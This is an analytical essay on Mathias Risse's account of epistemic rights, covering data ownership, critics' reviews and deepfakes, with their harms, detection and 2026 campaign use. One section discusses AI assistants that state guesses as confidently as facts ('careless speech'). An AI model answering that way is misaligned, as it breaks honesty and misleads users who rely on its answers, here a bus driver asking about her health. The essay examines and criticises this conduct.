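Since the 1970s, scholars have sorted human rights into three generations, which correspond to the French Revolution's liberty, equality and fraternity. The first consists of civil and political rights, the second of economic, social and cultural rights, and the third of rights that people hold as groups, such as self-determination. Risse proposes a fourth generation for digital lifeworlds, with epistemic rights at its centre.

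Risse finds a forerunner in the novelist H. G. Wells, who campaigned during the Second World War for a universal declaration of rights. One article of Wells's draft made it the community's duty to educate everyone and "to render all knowledge available". The Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations adopted in 1948, doesn't contain the word "knowledge". It protects knowers through freedom of opinion and the right to education, and it protects individuals from arbitrary interference with their privacy. Risse finds nothing in it that protects people as part of a collective epistemic object, which is unsurprising given its date.

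To fill the gaps, he goes through the four roles and considers what welfare, autonomy, dignity and self-government require in each.

| Role | Main rights Risse would add or strengthen |
|---|---|
| Individual subject | Education that includes digital literacy; measures by governments and companies against the systematic spread of falsehoods |
| Collective subject | Participation in the design of the data episteme |
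| Individual object | Protection of personal data; a right to be forgotten; protection of privacy and reputation against synthetic media |
| Collective object | Substantial, widely shared control over collected data |

Risse admits that this is a manifesto and that lawyers would have to make the rights more precise. The right to measures against falsehood is in some tension with his fourth chapter, where he preferred to treat truthfulness in public life as a shared value rather than an individual right. The two positions are compatible if people can demand only that governments and companies take reasonable steps, not that the steps succeed.

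The right to be forgotten would let people have information about themselves removed from search results and other data stores. Suppose a local newspaper reported that a woman stole a traffic cone when she was nineteen, and the story still comes up whenever someone searches for her name. Risse argues that computers, unlike people, retain information by default, so an old embarrassment can keep returning. He supports a right to removal when the information no longer helps predict how the person will behave, provided that removing it doesn't falsify history.

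Risse rejects a comprehensive right to truth but accepts a right to hide something true. He reconciles these positions by arguing that people need half-truths for the stories that give their lives direction, while nobody needs half-truths in another person's reputation. This argument helps little in the traffic cone case, because the newspaper's story is entirely true. The case for hiding the story depends mostly on the test of predictive value, which leaves open who should apply it. A bus company might consider a twenty-year-old conviction for drunk driving relevant long after the driver had stopped drinking.

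Risse also proposes a right to the exercise of genuinely human intelligence for Life 3.0, when humans might live alongside much more intelligent machines. One argument is that such machines would owe their existence to human intelligence and so have reason to respect it. The other draws on Bertrand Russell and Ronald Dworkin, who found value in human life without appealing to God. If the human mind is worthy of awe in a godless universe, Risse reasons, any intelligence could recognise this. The first argument is weak, since humans owe their existence to earlier animals but have rarely concluded that they must therefore respect other animals. The second is better, but machines could recognise the value of human intelligence and preserve it without letting humans exercise it freely. Risse doubts that either argument establishes a duty owed directly to humans.

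### Who should control the patterns

Shoshana Zuboff calls the economic system behind online search surveillance capitalism. She says Google at first used records of what people clicked on to improve its service. From about 2002, in her account, it also used them to predict what people would do and sold advertisers the benefit of those predictions. Other companies then copied the model. Zuboff calls the resulting power instrumentarian, because companies use a network of devices to predict and modify behaviour for profit. Risse largely accepts this diagnosis. He adds that individual rights will not be enough to change the system without stronger democracy and a fairer distribution of control over data.

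Risse's own proposal starts from the idea that data is valuable for the patterns it reveals. One search for "hand tremor causes" is worth almost nothing, but companies want patterns of the form "in country *C*, people with features *F* will do *A* in circumstances *K* with probability *p*". Risse calls these patterns social facts, Émile Durkheim's term for ways of acting that are general across a society and exist independently of any one person. He thinks that comparing data to oil, or to labour for which each user should be paid, overlooks the collective origin of these patterns.

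Risse argues that such patterns should be under collective control, drawing on Hugo Grotius's 1609 argument that nobody could own the high seas. Grotius reasoned that one ship's passage left room for every other ship, that everyone gained from open trade routes, and that nobody could occupy water as a farmer occupies a field. Risse thinks these points now apply better to ideas and patterns than to the sea, where fleets can exhaust the fish. Since countless people produced the patterns by living their lives, he presumes that no company should own them exclusively. Companies could still receive fair compensation for collecting and analysing data, and some incentive to do so.

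The argument is a good objection to monopoly but offers the driver little protection. Risse considers a case in which the way people type reveals the onset of a muscle disease, and insurers buy this information to reject applicants or raise premiums. If everyone controlled the pattern together, every insurer could use it. Risse would prohibit this use because, he says, privacy overrides collective control here. In another of his cases, campaigns buy data to identify voters they can persuade with messages the voters can't check. He would make such data widely available in the interest of democratic politics. That would be fairer to smaller campaigns, but it would expose the same voters to more of these messages.

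Risse also answers an objection about a shopkeeper who keeps a diary of what her customers like. He says she should not have to give it to a rival, because the problem is the concentration of control in a few giant companies. This distinction is reasonable, but it makes his principle look more like antitrust policy than a theory of who owns social facts.

### Whether societies can still choose

In a 2024 review, the political theorist E. Stefan Kehlenbach calls the identification of these epistemic problems the book's most important contribution. He is less convinced by Risse's reliance on public reason, and questions why it would survive and manage the change to Life 3.0 if that change would alter even how people understand life. He also finds the book technologically deterministic, as though society could neither steer nor prevent technological change. Kehlenbach warns political theorists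 of technology that their subject can quickly become irrelevant, as he thinks the metaverse did before the book was published. He also warns them to distrust the industry's promises, because companies use talk of general AI as marketing or distraction.

The charge of determinism is too strong. When Risse complains that democracies failed to upgrade their institutions, he assumes that they could have. In chapter 8 he recommends breaking up large technology companies and building public digital infrastructure, which would be pointless if technology followed a fixed course. His wording also became more cautious. In the 2021 paper, he wrote of the rights needed "as we progress into Life 3.0", but the corresponding passage in the book begins with "if".

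Kehlenbach's question about public reason is harder to answer. Risse can only hope that arguments will persuade a superior intelligence, and he concedes that such an intelligence would be hard to anticipate. AI has advanced much faster since 2024 than Kehlenbach's suspicion of the industry's marketing promises would have led readers to expect.

### When an assistant answers

The four roles extend easily to AI assistants, though Risse did not apply them there. If the driver asks an assistant about her hand, she gets, as an individual subject, one fluent answer instead of a page of links, so she has fewer chances to notice that sources disagree. She also has to judge whether the answer is a fact or a guess.

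A high score for accuracy doesn't settle this. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second for accuracy on its test of factual knowledge, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, but accuracy doesn't show what a model does when it lacks the answer. Suppose two assistants each answer 900 of 1,000 questions correctly. One guesses wrongly on the other 100, while the other admits that it doesn't know. They are equally accurate, but the driver can rely on every answer the second one gives.

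How testers score models is also a formatting decision. In the overall index that Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced in October, accuracy on this test counts for 10% and avoiding wrong guesses for 5%. A developer who wants a high rank therefore gains more from an extra point for accuracy than from an extra point for avoiding wrong guesses. The driver might prefer the opposite weighting for questions about her health.

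*Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2024) uses the term "careless speech" for plausible, confident answers that contain inaccuracies or misleading references. It describes the harm to science, education and shared truth as cumulative and long-term. In Risse's terms, the driver might have a claim against a provider whose assistant misinformed her, while the cumulative harm would be a matter of epistemic justice.

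That damage affects the driver as part of the collective subject. Coeckelbergh (2025), in *LLMs, Truth, and Democracy*, argues that risks such as hallucination, epistemic bubbles and bullshit undermine the knowledge on which democracy depends, especially if democracy requires more of citizens than it does on a minimalist theory. People who ask assistants about tremors will also ask them about ballots, and a habit of accepting fluent answers would carry over from one to the other.

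The driver also tells the assistant more about herself than she told the search engine. She may mention that she drives a bus, that her father had Parkinson's and that she hasn't told her employer. Some companies train later models on such conversations unless users opt out, so what she says can become part of a collective pattern. An assistant also meets Risse's definition of an epistemic actor, any "person or entity" that seeks or reveals information in a network, although he wrote his account of epistemic rights for humans.

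Coeckelbergh names education as one place to start, and Risse's first proposed right also supports education. A course could teach the driver to ask for sources and check them against a hospital's page, but not to recognise a guess from its wording when the assistant states guesses and facts with equal confidence. To address that problem, she would need a claim against the provider, which can train the assistant to decline more often and publish how often it guesses.

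## Deepfakes and trust in recorded evidence

Someone who doubts a written answer about a public event can look for a recording of it. Deepfakes make that check less reliable. They are synthetic video or audio that shows people doing or saying things they didn't. Risse wrote about them with Catherine Kerner in the 2021 paper and revised the argument for the sixth chapter of the book, *Beyond Porn and Discreditation* (2023). Both versions describe the technology as of mid-2020.

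### What deepfakes were in 2017

Deepfakes are named after a Reddit account, "deepfakes", whose user posted videos in 2017 that put the faces of famous actresses and singers on the bodies of pornographic performers. The method required many pictures of two people and a neural network in three parts. One part learned to reduce a picture of either face to a compact code for pose and expression. The other two each learned to rebuild one person's face from such a code. To swap the faces, the operator encoded a frame showing the first person, then used the part trained on the second person to rebuild the face, which produced the second person's face with the first person's expression.

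Film studios could already do something similar. The makers of *Forrest Gump* (1994) altered John F. Kennedy's mouth movements in old footage, but that took money and skill, whereas the new software ran on a good home computer. In the summer of 2019, the security firm Deeptrace tracked about 15,000 deepfakes online, 96% of them pornographic, as the philosopher Regina Rini reports in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* (2020).

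Risse expected deepfakes to find uses beyond pornography. He compared them to the early internet, which depended on pornography but later outgrew it. Pamela Anderson was the most searched-for person online for a decade. He was pessimistic about detection. Researchers had noticed that people in deepfakes blinked unnaturally, because the training pictures rarely showed closed eyes, but once they published this, forgers knew what to fix. Many writers in 2020 predicted that fakes would soon look perfect, and Risse concluded that detectors would then no longer work well.

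### Promises and perils for knowers and known

Risse looks for gains and losses from deepfakes in each of the four roles people have as knowers and known. Individual knowers lose when a fake replaces information they have a right to, as with videos that misrepresented Russian attacks in Syria. Deepfakes can also help knowers, as when a British health charity used them in 2019 to have the footballer David Beckham deliver a message about malaria in nine languages.

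Knowers also share standards of evidence, and a fabricated video alibi can force a court to spend time disproving it. Risse contrasts this with a promising use in medicine. Researchers trained algorithms to spot brain tumours using a set of scans of which only 10% were real, and these algorithms did as well as others trained entirely on real scans. That is useful, but artificial scans don't show anyone doing anything, so the example offers little support for deepfakes as most people understand them.

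The main example of deepfakes harming people as known is Rana Ayyub, an Indian investigative journalist. In April 2018 a pornographic deepfake with her face spread across India. The performer was younger and had different hair, so anyone familiar with Ayyub could tell that it wasn't her. Risse explains the harm through common knowledge. Viewers knew that others had seen the video, and that those others knew this too, so everyone could allude to her supposed intimate life. The video damaged her as a journalist even among people who didn't believe it, and a warning that it was fake would not have undone the harm.

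The fourth role concerns how people in general become known. Risse says everyone now lives with the possibility of appearing in someone else's production, though he adds that this affects some people, often women, far more than others. As an example of a benefit, he cites the Indian politician Manoj Tiwari, whose party used a deepfake in the 2020 Delhi election to show him addressing voters in Haryanvi, with an actor supplying the voice. The example is awkward because voters who didn't know the video was a deepfake would have understood Tiwari's message correctly but been wrong about which languages he spoke.

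Risse says deepfakes bring gains for every role, but he gives none for the individual as known. One of his other examples would fit that role. Survivors of abuse can use a virtual face on video to describe what happened and show emotion without revealing who they are. He still concludes that the harms are already concrete and the benefits much less certain.

### Art, fantasy and private files

Some deepfakes are examples of what Risse calls "epistemic experimentation", the use of information-gathering tools for another purpose, typically art or entertainment. The 2021 paper describes the idea, and the book gives it this name. Such deepfakes are neither successes nor failures of inquiry, just as a novelist who writes that it rained in Vienna on a certain day makes no mistake if the day was dry. Risse imagines the television series *The Crown* with the real royal family's faces on the actors.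 He also values satire because ridicule can restrain powerful people.

Whether a video counts as experimentation also depends on who sees it. In May 2018 the Flemish Socialist Party posted a deepfake in which Donald Trump urged Belgium to withdraw from environmental treaties. The party later said it had only wanted to provoke a conversation, but Rini notes that some commenters seem to have thought the video was real. A twenty-second clip of Risse's version of *The Crown*, posted without the title, could mislead people too.

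A harder case is a pornographic deepfake that its maker never shows to anyone. Risse thinks the law should mainly target distribution, because fantasising should not be punishable, even when it involves software. Kristen Collins, who reviewed the book in 2024, objects that this leaves open when a video counts as fantasy and when it counts as property, in law or in ethics. She recommends the work of the law professor Danielle Citron, who treats intimate privacy as a civil right. On Citron's approach, non-consensual pornography does more than damage a woman's reputation, because it threatens her equal chance to work, speak and form relationships. Collins also points out that Risse never mentions that Anderson was a victim of non-consensual pornography.

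Risse calls the boundary between fantasy and wrong thin, asks the law to draw it and wants special protection for the most vulnerable, so his position is more careful than a defence of private deepfakes. The book is also more hesitant than the paper about whether private fantasies of this kind are offensive. His account of Ayyub explains the emphasis on distribution, since common knowledge requires an audience. But unlike a daydream, a private deepfake is a file that a flatmate can find or a hacker can copy. Citron's approach accounts for this risk better because it starts from what the woman depicted stands to lose.

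The US Take It Down Act of 2025 punishes people who publish intimate deepfakes without consent, while a British law of the same year made it an offence in England and Wales to create them.

Risse also suggested that attacks like the one on Ayyub might become rarer once they could happen to anybody, because they would lose their thrill. This hasn't happened. In January 2026, the social media company X restricted image editing with its chatbot Grok after users made large numbers of sexualised pictures of real women.

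### How fakes weaken genuine recordings

Risse takes the phrase "epistemic backstop" from Rini, who uses it for the way recordings keep testimony honest. Sometimes a recording corrects a particular statement. Richard Nixon denied for months that he had known of the Watergate cover-up, until a tape from June 1972 showed him ordering the CIA to interfere with the investigation. More often, people speak carefully about public events because someone might have recorded those events. Rini thinks this second effect matters more.

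Regina Rini worries more that people will stop trusting recordings than that they will believe deepfakes. She expects a series of "backstop crises", public disputes about whether a recording is genuine, in which partisans will decide according to whom they like. Recordings would then be like paintings, only as reliable as the people who make them. Risse gives an early case from 2018, when Cameroon's communication minister dismissed as fake a video that Amnesty International believed showed soldiers executing civilians.

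A made-up example shows how a fake can weaken a genuine video. Suppose a video shows a mayor taking an envelope of cash. Beforehand, a viewer thought it equally likely that the mayor had and had not taken it. Assume that if the mayor did, the video would certainly exist. If it could exist only in that case, it settles the matter. Now suppose forgers would produce the same video in 1 of 5 cases in which the mayor took nothing. Bayes's rule multiplies the earlier odds by the ratio of the two probabilities:

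(1 : 1) × (1 ÷ 1/5) = 5 : 1

Even if the video is genuine, the odds of guilt rise only to 5 to 1, a probability of about 83%, because the viewer can't tell that it is genuine.

By Dretske's definition, which requires certainty, the video no longer carries the information that the mayor took the money. In *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020), the philosopher Don Fallis instead adopts Brian Skyrms's account, which allows for degrees, and argues that deepfakes reduce the amount of information videos carry to viewers. Skyrms measures that amount by how far a signal shifts the probabilities. A video that settles a question with even odds carries 1 bit, while the video of the mayor, at 5 to 1, carries about 0.35 bits. Fallis's version suits the example better, since odds of 5 to 1 are still worth knowing. In *Seeing is not believing*, he explains that the loss matters in practice because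 people have limited time and need some sources they can trust without much checking.

A second video from an unconnected stranger's phone, with the same chance of being fake, would raise the odds to 25 to 1. But Rini points out that machine learning lets forgers respond efficiently when someone challenges their evidence. If whoever faked the first video would always fake a second, the odds would stay at 5 to 1.

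The figure of 1 in 5 is arbitrary, and critics of the alarm about deepfakes dispute how high such figures will go. Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Apocalypse*, argues that deepfakes are much less worrying once we recognise how social norms contribute to people's trust in recordings. If a newspaper's checks let a fake through in only 1 of 100 cases, its video of the mayor raises the odds to 100 to 1. In *Deepfakes shallow epistemic graves*, Paloma Atencia-Linares and Marc Artiga reply to Fallis that false positives may increase without much reducing the value of images as evidence.

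Habgood-Coote also cites the long history of faked photographs as a precedent. Rini too cites the pictures from which Stalin's censors removed his former allies. But she told Axios for *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019) that when Photoshop made photographs easy to alter, people could still rely on video and audio, and that she wasn't sure there was anything left to rely on after those.

Risse finds some comfort in the period before photography. Ivan Illich and Barry Sanders held that an oath could end a legal case against a free man until the twelfth century. If they are right, people had no generally accepted backstop between then and the invention of photography, and had to judge witnesses by their record and other evidence. Risse worries that large democracies may find it harder to live without a backstop than medieval villages did, because such democracies became widespread while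 recordings were available. But Americans had elected presidents for half a century before photography, so a large republic can at least begin without it.

Trusting recordings too much also causes problems. Investigators used Abraham Zapruder's film of the Kennedy assassination to decide among conflicting witnesses. They assumed that it covered all the shots, though the first may have come before Zapruder started filming. Conspiracy theorists later seized on the resulting inconsistencies. Risse presents the early shot as established, while Rini more cautiously attributes that idea to the journalist Max Holland.

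### What has happened since

Risse was right that people would struggle to spot fakes. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, a review of the evidence, cites research in which people did no better than chance and overestimated their own ability. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel et al., 2024) pooled 56 papers on fake video, audio, images and text and found an average accuracy of about 55.5%, not reliably better than guessing. Suppose a viewer is right 55% of the time about both real and fake videos. If this viewer decides the video of the mayor looks real, the odds of guilt rise only from 5:1 to about 6:1.

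The evidence on denial is more mixed. *Do deepfake videos undermine our epistemic trust?*, a 2023 study of tweets about the Russian invasion of Ukraine, found users dismissing genuine footage as deepfaked. Politicians may gain less from such denials than Rini feared. In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2025) ran experiments with more than 15,000 Americans on real political scandals. A politician who called the story misinformation won back some support when people had read about the scandal, but not when they had seen it on video. They collected their data between 2020 and 2022, when convincing fakes were rarer, so video may now be somewhat easier to deny.

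AI-generated media spread into politics later than many people feared. According to PolitiFact, AI did not play an outsized part in misinformation about the 2024 US election, and people trying to deceive voters still mostly used older methods, such as staged or misdescribed pictures. By 11 October 2026, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 campaign videos for the midterms made at least partly with AI. More than $137 million had been spent on them, compared with less than $50,000 on such videos in 2024 (Rogelberg, 2026, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*). Loreben Tuquero of the journalism institute Poynter later put the midterm total at $187 million (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*).

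The count includes AI pictures that replace stock footage of things like handshakes, so many of these advertisements were not deepfakes, but others clearly were. Ken Paxton's Senate campaign in Texas showed his opponent, James Talarico, writing in a Bible with a crayon and giving a speech about God and gender that he never gave. In Risse's terms, this wrongs voters as knowers and Talarico as someone they are trying to know.

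More than 70% of the 220 videos did not disclose that they contained AI material. The real share may be higher. Michael Franz, co-director of the Wesleyan Media Project, explains in its *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* that the researchers catch obvious deepfakes but miss subtler uses of AI, because the federal government and many states don't require labels. According to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), more than 30 states had passed a law on AI-generated media in political advertising by June 2026, most commonly one requiring a disclaimer.

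Labelling only some fakes does little for trust in genuine recordings. If labels cover 30% of fakes, an unlabelled video of the mayor raises the odds of guilt to about 7 to 1, compared with 5 to 1 without any labelling. Labels would have to cover 95% of fakes to raise the odds to 100 to 1.

Labels also don't prevent all of the harm, even when people read and believe them. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, showed participants a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing. Many who accepted a warning that the video was fake still relied on the video when judging the person's guilt. This supports Risse's explanation of what happened to Ayyub.

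The European Union has gone further than US federal law. Its AI Act requires companies whose systems generate such material to mark it in a machine-readable way, and requires those who publish deepfakes to disclose that they are artificial. The Act set both duties to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving companies more time to add the marks for systems already on the market, but it proposed no delay to the duty to disclose. Evidently artistic or satirical works need only a discreet notice that doesn't spoil the work, which leaves room for Risse's epistemic experimentation. People who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes are exempt from the duty to disclose, so someone who makes a deepfake of a neighbour as a private joke need not label it.
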